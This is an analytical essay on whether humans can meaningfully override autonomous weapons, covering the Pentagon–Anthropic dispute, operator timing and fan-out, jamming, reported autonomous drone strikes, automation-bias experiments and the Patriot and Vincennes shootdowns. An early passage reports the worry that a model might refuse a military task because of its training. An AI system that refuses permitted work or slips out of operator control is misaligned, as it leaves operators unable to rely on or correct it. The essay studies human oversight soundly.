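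Sean Parnell, the Department's spokesman, said the Department didn't want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement (San Mateo Daily Journal). But he also said it would not let any company dictate how it makes operational decisions (Salcedo, 2026, *Pentagon’s Anthropic Request Is Simple, Common-Sense*).

Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, gave the fullest account of the Department's reasoning, as reported in SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. He described having 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile, when a human operator might not be able to pick out the target, and using a laser to protect sleeping soldiers from drones. He said that Anthropic offered exceptions for cases like these, but that exceptions don't work because he can't predict everything the armed forces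 might use AI for over the next 20 years. He added that the Department was developing procedures to allow different levels of autonomy depending on the risk, and that it needed a partner that wouldn't back out halfway.

Michael also worried about reliability, but for a different reason from Amodei. In a memorandum of 2 March, he warned that Anthropic might disable a model or change its behaviour during a military operation. The district court found it undisputed that Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down a model once it is deployed. A model might still refuse a task because of its training, and a refusal could be as deadly as a mistake for a crew facing a missile.

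The Department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws. The district court struck down one designation in August as unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. In September, a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the majority took seriously the prospect that "overly constrained AI models" could shut down and cause operations to fail. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse expects it to agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

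Neither Amodei's statement nor Michael's account gives a failure rate, and "reliable enough" means little unless the use is specified. A model that can't tell a fighter from a farmer might still be good enough to recognize an incoming missile in space. Michael understandably wants to avoid negotiating each use with a supplier, but nobody can test a model for uses nobody has predicted. The Department could still require its own test for each use as it comes up. It already evaluates every new Claude model before operational use, partly by comparing the model's answers with people's on realistic tasks.

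## Does the operator have the time and the link to intervene?

Much of the disagreement about override is over measurable facts: how many seconds the operator has, how many machines they are watching, and whether a stop command can reach the weapon. These differ so much between a ship's gun and four aircraft waiting in a valley that a general claim about override is likely to be wrong about one of them.

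### Time available and time needed

The hypersonic missile in Emil Michael's example leaves 90 seconds to respond. A ship may have about that long against an ordinary anti-ship missile, because the missile flies low and the ship's radar can't detect it until it comes over the horizon. The operator gets only part of that time, because the radar needs a moment to confirm the detection and the crew has to launch an interceptor early enough to hit the missile at a safe distance.

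The table uses round, illustrative numbers. The missile appears 27 kilometres away. The interceptor flies at 900 metres per second and has to hit the missile at least 4.5 kilometres out.

| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time from the horizon to the ship | 90 s | 30 s |
| Last 4.5 km, which the missile must not reach | −15 s | −5 s |
| Interceptor's flight | −5 s | −5 s |
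| Confirming the radar track | −5 s | −5 s |
| Left for the operator | 65 s | 15 s |

Cummings's figure of half a second for a person to see a problem and react doesn't include the time needed to decide whether to intervene. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of people supervising fleets of inspection drones, has more useful figures from its preliminary trials. Pilots needed about 5 seconds to understand a drone's situation and another 33 to steer it out of trouble by hand. Replanning its route took 51 seconds. A weapon's operator might well need longer, because these pilots were not under fire or deciding whether to kill anyone.

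Suppose a ship has 15 seconds to respond to a fast missile, and its operator needs 5.5 seconds to understand and veto one launch. With a single missile, the operator has almost ten seconds to spare. If four missiles arrive together, checking each in turn takes 22 seconds, which is longer than the ship has.

Soldiers defending a camp against small drones can be just as short of time. If a drone flies at 40 metres per second, and they detect it 800 metres away and must stop it by 200 metres, they also have 15 seconds. In July 2026 the US Marine Corps selected a system called Bullfrog, which tracks drones and automatically aims a firearm at them, according to JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*. A person who also had to aim would have little time to think.

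Five seconds is also only enough to read the screen. An operator who suspects that the "missile" is really an airliner will want to check with somebody, and there may be no time. (American Patriot crews had very little time when they shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, though their trust in the machine mattered too.)

People do have time to decide whether to switch the weapon to automatic mode, and when to switch it off again. A captain can make this decision minutes or hours ahead, after checking for airliners and fishing boats nearby. This is real control, but it is much closer to setting limits before launch than to overriding the weapon.

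The radar mission gives the operator 80 minutes, but the operator can correct a mistake only between the moment it appears on the screen and the moment it can no longer be undone. Suppose that at 05:34 the software selects the generator shed as a target, and the nearest aircraft is 1.8 kilometres away, flying at 30 metres per second. The operator has one minute to stop the attack. If switching to manual control takes 38 seconds, as it did for the inspection pilots, the operator can look away from that aircraft for at most 22 seconds.

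A slow mission gives people plenty of time to call it off, for example because headquarters has cancelled the bombers. But they may have hardly more time to catch one bad decision by the weapon than they would in missile defence.

### How many machines one person can watch

Engineers call the number of machines that one person can handle *fan-out*. Olsen and Wood, whose work *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes, estimated it from how long a robot can work alone and how long each interaction takes. The usual formula is:

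Fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a machine can manage without attention. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to deal with it, including working out what is going on. The number of machines one person can handle is neglect time divided by interaction time, plus one for the machine the person is dealing with while the others run by themselves. With 60 seconds of neglect time and 15 of interaction time, one person can handle five machines. If neglect time falls to 10 seconds, the result is 1.7, so the person can't keep up with even two.

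In Olsen and Wood's tests, people sent simulated robots on a search, and the benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight. Olsen and Wood thought this number depended heavily on the task. The timings in *FleetScape* imply a similar number. Each drone needed the pilot's attention every 263 seconds on average, and half of those interactions were take-offs that needed about 5 seconds of attention. The average interaction must then have lasted between 22 and 28 seconds, so one person could handle roughly nine to twelve drones.

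One operator can handle more machines at once when the machines choose their own methods. *Plan or not* (2014) measured this number, called fan-out, in a search-and-rescue task and got 2.30 for a robot that could plan and 1.66 for one that couldn't. People spent less of their time on the robot that could plan, which left more for other work.

But fan-out measures how much work a person can get out of robots, not how many weapons that person can stop in time. The software in the radar mission might need no help for the full 80 minutes, and with interactions of 38 seconds, the formula would then give a fan-out of 127.

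For a supervisor with a veto, neglect time should mean how long it is safe to ignore an aircraft, which is 22 seconds in the shed example. If checking each aircraft takes 5 seconds, the formula gives 22 ÷ 5 + 1, or 5.4 aircraft. One person could just about watch the four aircraft, but would have to scan them without a break for 80 minutes and spot any problem within 5 seconds. This would also depend on no two aircraft going wrong at the same time.

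That hope may be misplaced, because fan-out is based on averages. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates how busy one person would be if they occasionally helped ten robots learning to handle objects. In the test-tube task, which needed the most help, the person would be busy 31% of the time. The paper warns that such averages don't limit how many alerts can come at once or how long they can wait. Even if the alerts came at random, the person would already be busy when nearly one in three arrived.

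Alerts from aircraft that share a plan will tend to come together. If the radar truck moves, all four aircraft may change what they are doing at the same moment. If each alert takes 38 seconds to handle, the operator wouldn't get to the last one for almost two minutes.

### One commander and a hundred robots

Military drones have usually needed at least one operator each, according to figures from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in *GURU* (2026). DARPA's OFFSET programme tried to change this with swarms of up to 250 flying and ground robots in mock towns on army training sites. In one team's final field exercise, a single "swarm commander" deployed more than 100 robots at once (Adams, Hamell and Walker, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, 2023).

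In Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Julie Adams compares the commander's job to a quarterback's. The commander used a virtual-reality display to start a prepared mission plan, then picked further "plays" from a set the team had written in advance, adjusted them and sent them to many vehicles at once. The commander didn't steer the robots, which handled the details themselves, including calling for a replacement when a battery ran low.

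Adams asked the commander to rate their workload, stress and fatigue every ten minutes. In the final exercise, the team also fed readings from body sensors into an algorithm that estimated workload from five components. The estimate often crossed the overload threshold, but the commander still completed the missions. Adams says these periods lasted three to five minutes and usually came when something was going wrong, such as on a day with 29 mph winds. In one mission segment, the longest unbroken overload lasted 3 minutes and 35 seconds, and 95% of the estimates were in the normal range (Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*).

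A second OFFSET team, led by Northrop Grumman, had one operator control up to 174 vehicles. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes the crew around that operator: a commander who decided what to do next, an engineer who monitored the vehicles' health, a field operations officer, and eight or nine people who helped with logistics and safety. Errors in navigation and sensing kept the ground robots from entering buildings, so the swarm mostly scouted, and the "hostiles" it looked for were printed markers.

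These results show that one person can give useful orders to a hundred robots, but the exercises weren't designed to test whether that person could catch one robot about to attack the wrong thing. In a three-and-a-half-hour mission, a commander who divided their attention equally among 100 robots could give each about two minutes in total. Being overloaded for three and a half minutes does little harm while robots are mapping a street, but armed robots could carry out several attacks in that time.

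Adams also found that workload rose while the commander was adjusting a play and dropped sharply once the play had gone out. A weapon that chooses its own methods does most of its choosing after that point. Low workload then may mean that the robots are coping well, or that the commander no longer has much to do with their decisions.

*Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska et al., 2026) reports an experiment in which 34 people watched seven-second clips of simulated swarms of 4 to 24 coloured drones. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and the viewers had to name its colour. Their accuracy fell when the swarm grew by eight drones from one clip to the next and improved when it shrank by eight, but small changes made little difference. An armed swarm may change size just when the operator most needs to follow it, because reinforcements arrive or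 the enemy shoots half of it down.

Hunt and colleagues point out that software can do most of this kind of monitoring. An alarm can report that an aircraft has disappeared, but it would miss the danger to the clinic, as the planner did.

All of these operators also needed a working link, at least most of the time. Adams says some vehicles inevitably lost contact among the buildings. In DARPA's earlier CODE programme, one commander supervised several cooperating aircraft, and *GURU* notes that some trials took place without communications or satellite navigation. The aircraft could continue following their instructions, but a commander without a link can't stop them.

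### Why jamming favours weapons without operators

A jammer drowns out a radio signal by transmitting on the same frequencies. In open air, a signal weakens with the square of the distance. If a drone is ten kilometres from its operator and one kilometre from an enemy jammer of the same power, the jamming is a hundred times stronger at the drone than the operator's commands. So the link tends to fail near the target, where the operator would most want to call off a bad attack.

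Armies can counter jamming by switching frequencies, using antennas that pick up less of it, or flying drones that trail a fibre-optic cable. They can also let the drone finish the attack by itself. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, says that in Ukraine both sides had used machine vision on a large scale only for the last stage of an attack, in which an operator picks a target and the software locks on to it. Jamming then stops the operator from cancelling the attack, but a human has still chosen the target.

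The next step is to remove the link. A drone that transmits nothing is harder to detect, has no link to jam and doesn't tie up a pilot. When jamming is heavy, its software can hit more targets than pilots do, even if it is less accurate than a pilot with a working link. Suppose pilots hit their target on 80% of flights when the link holds, but jamming lets it hold on only 30%. They then hit on 24% of all flights, so software that hits on 40% does better. These figures are invented, but they show why a commander facing heavy jamming might accept a machine with poor judgment. They leave out whatever else the drone might strike.

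### Bakhmut, 2024

On 10 June 2026, New Scientist reported that Ukrainian forces had used fully autonomous drones to kill Russian soldiers two years earlier. The source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer speaking at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. Ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar and then went into what he called "Terminator mode". He said that there was no connection to the drones, not even video, and that "everything it sees will be killed" (Tom's Hardware, *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*, 2026).

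Before launch, people set the area and decided to use the autonomous mode. Smith's *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update* describes the drones as searching inside a defined area, and the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) says they were set to destroy anything in it. "Anything" can't be literal, because the software must have had some kind of target profile to distinguish targets from objects such as trees. The profile probably covered people and vehicles, but the published accounts don't give it. Within that profile, the drones chose whom and what to attack.

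Ukrainian forces later sent piloted drones to inspect the area and concluded that the autonomous ones had killed "a couple of soldiers" and destroyed a truck. The inspection could not show how the drones had chosen their targets or whether a soldier had been trying to surrender, and on a busy front another weapon could have caused some of the damage. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) makes the general point that weapons with little or no data link may leave no operator logs or video, which makes violations harder to prove and easier to deny.

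Kokhanovskyy is the only source for this claim. Kyiv hasn't confirmed it and officially doesn't let AI control the final stage of an attack on people. Kokhanovskyy also has a commercial interest in such weapons. A June piece in Small Wars Journal (2026) says he is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones that needs a human only at the last step. But a supplier has an obvious reason not to invent a test that broke its own government's policy, so the account is plausible.

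### Zaporizhzhia, 2026

On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. The New York Times published its investigation in August. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), operators had directed the drone to that petrol station, and developers had trained its software to recognise propane tanks. The drone could stay on course using terrain images stored on its computer, and it was meant to select its final target itself as it approached. It failed to manoeuvre around a nearby building and did not reach the station.

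The evidence is better than for Bakhmut. Ukrainian investigators examined wreckage from several Molniya drones and found cameras and small Nvidia computers, but no antennas for contact with an operator. About six drones had flown together, and none was transmitting. The computer's contents weren't encrypted, so experts could search the code for the kinds of object the drone would attack. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the hardware was its Jetson Orin, a civilian module.

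Most of this evidence comes from one side in the war. Meduza notes that the reporters saw two other drones from the attack, and that the wreckage of the one that killed the three people does not appear in the article. A missing antenna shows that nobody was steering the drone, but not what its software was targeting in the last seconds.

*Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) uses the same label as most coverage. "Fully autonomous" is accurate about the link but a little misleading about the choice of target. If the target was the petrol station, a human chose it and the machine chose only the aim point. If the target was a propane tank, the machine chose it from a profile. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) takes the second view, saying that the operators selected a category and not a victim, which makes it hard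 to say who is liable for the deaths.

An override might not have saved anyone. A pilot with a video link might have steered around the building, although pilots crash too. But a pilot following the same orders would then have flown on to the propane tanks, where a hit could have killed more people. The link mattered less here than the decision people made before launch to send an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city.

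### Libya, 2020

The older and more famous case, the Kargu-2 drone, is weaker evidence than either of these. The United Nations panel wrote that such weapons were programmed to attack without needing a data connection to an operator. It didn't say whether the drones were operating that way during the attacks it reported, or whether they killed anybody, though headlines described the first killing by an autonomous weapon. The manufacturer, STM, has said that an operator has to approve an attack. Without knowing which mode the drones were in, nobody can say what people set before launch and what the machine chose.

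### What a weapon should do when the link fails

In the April 2026 summary of the CCW talks, quoted by JURIST, the chair asks states to ensure that autonomous weapons can be "deactivated in a timely manner", but doesn't specify a time limit. Scholars have suggested standards ranging from "sufficient time for deliberation" to direct control "at all times". Elliot Winter, the law lecturer who wrote the JURIST piece, prefers the strict end of that range. Taken literally, control at all times would rule out any weapon that can keep attacking while its link is down, even for a minute.

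The simplest way to protect the operator's veto is to make the weapon abort when it loses contact, so that silence never counts as permission. But this also lets a jammer stop the weapon. If the link holds on only 30% of flights, an army that accepts this rule needs more than three times as many drones to deliver the same number of attacks. It also has to decide how long the link must be down before the weapon aborts. An aircraft that waits 20 seconds before aborting will travel 600 metres, a third of the way to the shed.

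A better version lets the aircraft keep flying when the link drops, and climb or move to regain the signal, but not start a new attack. It may still finish an attack on a target that a person has already confirmed. If the operator had confirmed the radar truck at 05:30 and the link failed at 05:34, the aircraft could still hit the truck but could not switch to the shed. This keeps much of the military value and is close to what lock-on software already does. It doesn't protect ambulances that pull up beside the truck after the link fails.

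Timed self-deactivation needs no link, so jamming can't prevent it. If the aircraft could attack for only ten minutes of the mission instead of 80, the 0.13 expected wrong attacks in the earlier example would fall to about 0.02. But a timer can't stop an attack that happens before it expires, and the Zaporizhzhia drone, on a one-way trip to a fixed place, would probably have hit the building before any practical timer ran out. Deactivation also has to leave the weapon harmless. Some of the Russian drones in that attack failed to explode and stayed largely intact, and a drone in that state with a live warhead is a danger to whoever finds it.

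Designers could also require a pause between the software picking a new target and an aircraft attacking it, and show the choice on the operator's screen straight away. To cover all four aircraft changing targets at once, at 38 seconds each, the pause would have to be about two and a half minutes. That delay would usually be acceptable in the radar mission, though the truck might drive off in the meantime. A ship with 15 seconds couldn't wait that long. The pause is useless without a link, so the software would also have to suspend attacks whenever the link is down.

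The jammed front line supports the critics of override. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that human control there is "reduced to an illusion", and if Kokhanovskyy's account is right, nobody could have stopped the drones near Bakhmut once they had switched modes. People who would rely on limits, testing or a commander's decision can reply that this is why safeguards have to come before launch, but Bakhmut is weak evidence for those safeguards too. The drones apparently had a limit on where they could attack and a very loose one on what they could attack, and that protects civilians only if there are none in the area. In Zaporizhzhia, the drone's failure to get around a building is the sort of fault that test flights can find, but better navigation would have brought it to the propane tanks.

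Defenders of override have a good case when missions are slower, the link usually holds, one person watches only a handful of machines, and the software has to wait before acting on a new target. The operator then has enough time to intervene. The OFFSET commander, with a hundred robots and about two minutes for each, would not have enough time.

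## Do operators notice errors and overrule the machine?

Suppose the link holds and the operator has minutes to respond. At 05:34 the software in the radar mission chooses the generator shed as its target. The change appears on the operator's screen, and the operator can stop the attack by pressing one button. Whether the clinic keeps its power then depends on how people behave when they supervise a machine.

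Operators may show *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) divides automation bias into errors of commission, in which people act on bad advice, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. An operator with a veto mostly risks errors of omission. The aircraft will hit the shed unless the operator intervenes, and no alarm will sound because the shed scores well in the software's formula.

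### Why watching is harder than doing

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate the tasks they understand and leave people the rest, which is often the hardest part. Operators also lose skill at tasks they no longer perform, yet they must take over when something unusual goes wrong. An officer who used to plan air raids might well spot the flaw in the bait plan, but an army that buys planning software will train fewer such officers.

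Operators' attention also fades over time. In the 1940s Norman Mackworth, a psychologist working for the Royal Air Force, had volunteers watch a pointer tick round a dial for two hours and report the occasional double jump. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half hour. The switch to the shed comes 54 minutes into the radar mission, which is past the point where Mackworth's volunteers began to miss more.

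Even attentive people understand less when they only watch. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris (1995) gave people a simulated car-navigation task with a computer adviser that later failed. People who had left all the choices to the computer understood the situation less well, and they decided more slowly once they had to manage alone. The effect was smaller when people had kept some part in the decision.

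Long practice with a machine may not help operators notice its errors, because people can learn to make the same ones. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports an experiment in which people who had worked with a biased aid kept making its errors after the researchers took it away, and extended the bias to ambiguous cases.

People can become worse at supervising a machine when it is more reliable. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied.

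This kind of trust can be reasonable. With the well-tested weapon from the earlier example, which gets 1 attack in 1,000 wrong, only about one in 190 of the operator's vetoes would be correct. An operator who got feedback would soon learn to leave the machine alone, and would nearly always be right to. But if an enemy starts disguising lorries as radar trucks, or the weapon is used in a town unlike its test range, the error rate is no longer 1 in 1,000, and the operator still has the habit of leaving the machine alone.

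### What people do with wrong advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries on a simple military task. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. An adviser then gave an opinion, and participants could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had been extensively tested or was still being tested, and whether it was right. Some participants got no advice in some rounds.

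People changed 23% of their answers after getting advice. When the adviser was an AI, their chance of changing an answer depended on how much they had heard and read about AI. Horowitz and Kahn estimate that this chance was 19% for the least familiar people, 29% for those with middling familiarity, and 22% for the most familiar. So a little knowledge of AI seems to make people defer to it most. But changing an answer wasn't necessarily a mistake, since much of the advice was correct.

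In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had been to university. They measured automation bias only in rounds where people had AI advice and could check the aircraft against a guide. When the advice was wrong, the cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the civilians about 18%, after adjustment for differences such as age and practice scores.

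The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, and treats this as algorithm aversion. That figure is probably much too high. If half the advice was correct, the cadets got correct advice in about 258 of their 516 rounds, and the paper counts 229 of these as rejections. But the cadets had identified 77% of the aircraft correctly when practising without advice, so in many of the supposed rejections they were presumably right already and had nothing to change. The same problem would make the 8% and 18% figures somewhat too low, since people who had already given the wrong answer couldn't switch to it.

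*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports a far more alarming result. Participants in a simulated drone mission saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its own answer, participants answered again, and then they decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had warned them that it could be wrong, but its advice was in fact random.

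When the robot disagreed, people reversed their answer 58% of the time in the first experiment, which had 135 participants, and 67% of the time in the second, which had 423. Their first answers were right 72% and 65% of the time, but accuracy fell to 54% and 41% when the robot disagreed. They were less willing to change an answer of "civilians" than an answer of "enemies", so they seem to have taken the killing seriously even though it was simulated.

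The results most likely differ because the cadets could check the advice by comparing the aircraft with a guide, whereas Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory of a symbol. In Holbrook's first experiment, those who deferred to the robot had rated their initial confidence at 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who did not. Another difference is that Holbrook's participants were students and members of the public.

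An Australian study by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, fits this explanation. People decided whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes, with or without AI software that labelled what was on the screen. The labels made no significant difference in simple scenes, where people trusted their own eyes.

The largest of the recent military studies found that operators trusted the machine too little. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, describes two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real AI targeting system. According to its abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. *The Effect of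 Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, an international lawyer at the University of Haifa, describes what appears to be the same research. It reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers, and that there was no evidence of automation bias. Shereshevsky warns against reading too much into a single study.

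Even so, the result is evidence against the common assumption that soldiers approve whatever a computer proposes, but it doesn't show that they catch its errors. The study compared information from an AI with information from a human officer, and soldiers could trust the AI less than the officer and still trust it too much.

Familiarity with a machine may narrow that gap. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser in a simulated command centre. The cadets then chose how many soldiers and how many civilians to sacrifice in a hypothetical war. After their adviser recommended minimizing total deaths, 49% of those with a robot and 48% of those with a human changed their choice. The study had no group that reconsidered without advice, so some cadets might have changed their choice anyway.

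### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three people. The Patriot is a ground-based air-defence system. Its software tracks and classifies whatever the radar detects, and the system can fire automatically.

On 23 March 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, because of its flight path. The battery sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically but got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. The Patriot crew saw only a symbol on a screen. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they knew little about what else was flying nearby. They had about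 a minute to decide, and fired in what they thought was self-defence.

The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, published in 2004, found that the software's criteria for recognizing anti-radiation missiles were too broad for the threat in Iraq. The crew had trained mainly on generic threats and had little preparation for false alarms. The inquiry also concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

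On 2 April a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. This time the system had reported a ballistic missile. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about autonomous weapons, explains that after the Tornado was lost, Patriot units had begun keeping their launchers on standby so that a person would have to act before anything fired. When the false missile appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready, but did not mean to launch. The order removed the human check, and the system, which was still in automatic mode, fired at once.

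A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot operated largely automatically and that the army had trained operators to trust its software. The task force wanted operators to have more control. But it also noted that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties among some 60 Patriot units, so even a very rare error was likely to kill someone eventually. Horowitz and Kahn describe a cascade of human and machine failures, made easier by an established practice of defaulting to the automatic settings.

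John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on the Patriot for decades, blamed uncritical trust in the system. He thought the army's routine drills had left crews without the expertise to question the software's output. He also doubted that people could sit through long, quiet watches and then suddenly exercise good judgment.

More scepticism alone might not have saved the Tornado. The Patriot crew had a minute, far more than the five seconds or so that an operator needs to read a screen, but they had almost no other information to check the software's answer against. If the aircraft had been a missile, as the software reported, waiting might have killed them. Narrower criteria for classifying a target as a missile and working communications would have given them a much better chance of avoiding the mistake.

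### The Vincennes, 1988

People can also make a terrible decision with correct data. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected the identification.

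The US Navy's investigation found that Aegis had recorded an aircraft that was climbing and sending a civilian transponder code, but members of the crew told the captain that a fighter was descending towards the ship. The large screens in the combat centre didn't show altitude, so the crew had to read it from smaller displays. The captain had less than four minutes to decide. The investigators thought that stress and the expectation of an attack had led the crew to distort what the instruments showed.

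If the crew of the *Vincennes* had believed their instruments, 290 people would probably have lived. It doesn't follow that the ship should have fired automatically, since nobody knows what a weapon programmed for that situation would have done. But anyone who wants a human to make the final decision because machines make mistakes has to account for this case. It also makes "trust the machine less" poor advice for a Patriot crew, who need a way to tell when the machine is wrong.

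### Approving targets that software recommends

Armies now use decision-support software on a large scale to search intelligence data and recommend targets. People approve a target, and forces then strike it with a separate weapon. David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, distinguished in Task & Purpose between AI "supporting the kill chain" and AI "controlling the kill chain". The systems that Israel used in Gaza and the United States used in Iran are the supporting kind, so they provide evidence about how people treat a machine's advice, but not about how well people supervise an autonomous weapon.

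In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call reported that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. Israeli intelligence officers told the outlets that they often spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man.

The Israeli military rejected this account. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues also think the reports of approvals within seconds were probably wrong. They cite a later Washington Post investigation and say Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels Israeli commanders had chosen to accept.

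If that's right, the approvals may be weak evidence of automation bias. An analyst who approves a target quickly because the rules allow a certain error rate is following a policy. Training the analyst to be more sceptical wouldn't change the policy, and responsibility would lie with the commanders who set it.

A commenter at Schneier on Security noticed that *Black Box Warfare* repeats the reports of 20-second approvals but also finds strong aversion to AI. Both could be true, because people answering a survey have no queue of targets and no commander asking for more strikes. They may also be more careful because they know researchers are watching.

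The number of targets in the queue limits how long an operator can spend on each. At 20 seconds each, one person could get through 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. At half an hour each, it would take nearly nine years. Shereshevsky compares a human process that finds 100 targets a year with an AI system that finds 50 a day. One person reviewing all 50 in an eight-hour shift would have less than ten minutes for each, even without a break.

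The United States has had a similar debate about its war with Iran. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, quote Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander of US forces in the region, saying humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". They also report that an army team of 20 using the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main targeting software, had earlier matched the targeting work that 2,000 people did in 2003. Kahn and colleagues say such software helped American forces attack thousands of targets in Iran in a short time.

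The strike on the Iranian girls' school, which reportedly resulted from outdated data, drew attention to this way of working. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* warns that people have less chance to deliberate when AI systems produce recommendations faster than people can question them. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval might not be enough to control AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

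The school case is strong evidence that people can approve a target that is wrongly labeled. It doesn't establish whether anyone deferred to an AI, because an old database entry could also have misled a staff of 2,000. A staff that large might, however, have been more likely to include someone who knew the building had become a school.

### Which remedies work

The results for training are the most encouraging. The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians. But Kahn and colleagues didn't assign anyone to training at random, and the cadets differed in other ways. They got 77% right in practice, while the civilians got 52%, barely better than guessing. The difference in automation bias remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, so skill may not explain all of it. The cadets also took the survey in 2025, three years after the civilians, when AI was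 much more familiar.

Another remedy is to tell people how reliable the machine is. In the same experiment, cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was still in testing. For civilians, the rates were nearly the same, at 11.7% and 11.4%. So a label about testing can help people who know how to interpret it. It wouldn't have helped in the radar mission, because the planner had passed its tests on a desert range that had no clinic.

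Shereshevsky reports that in Israel, showing more detailed data behind a recommendation eliminated the gap between approvals of AI and human intelligence. Such detail makes people more willing to use good advice, but it doesn't necessarily help them reject bad advice. Kahn and colleagues warn that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, and they cite a review that found more promise in designs that make people verify the output themselves.

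Holbrook and colleagues suggest forcing people to think before they hear from the machine. They cite a study in which similar interventions reduced overtrust in a computer that helped people plan healthy meals. But their own participants committed to an answer before the robot spoke, and most still changed their answers when it disagreed. Thinking first probably helps much more when people have more to go on than an imperfect memory of a symbol.

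A second adviser could argue the other side. In Tossell's study, a single adviser first made the case to cadets for minimizing total deaths, then recommended protecting civilians. Of the 30 cadets who changed their choice after the first argument, 28 changed it again after the second, and about half of the 30 returned to their original choice. The cadets were willing to reconsider, but they may partly have followed whichever advice came last. Tossell and colleagues recommend presenting competing values at the same time.

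Requiring the operator's consent, instead of offering a veto, is the remedy most relevant to override. Heath Ruff, S. Narayanan and Mark Draper (2002) had 12 people supervise one, two or four simulated drones with a decision aid that was correct either 95% or 100% of the time. Requiring people to approve the aid's proposals had clear performance advantages over letting the aid act unless someone objected. The sample is very small, but the result has a plausible explanation. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, and an operator with a veto can allow the attack on the shed by doing nothing instead of having to approve it.

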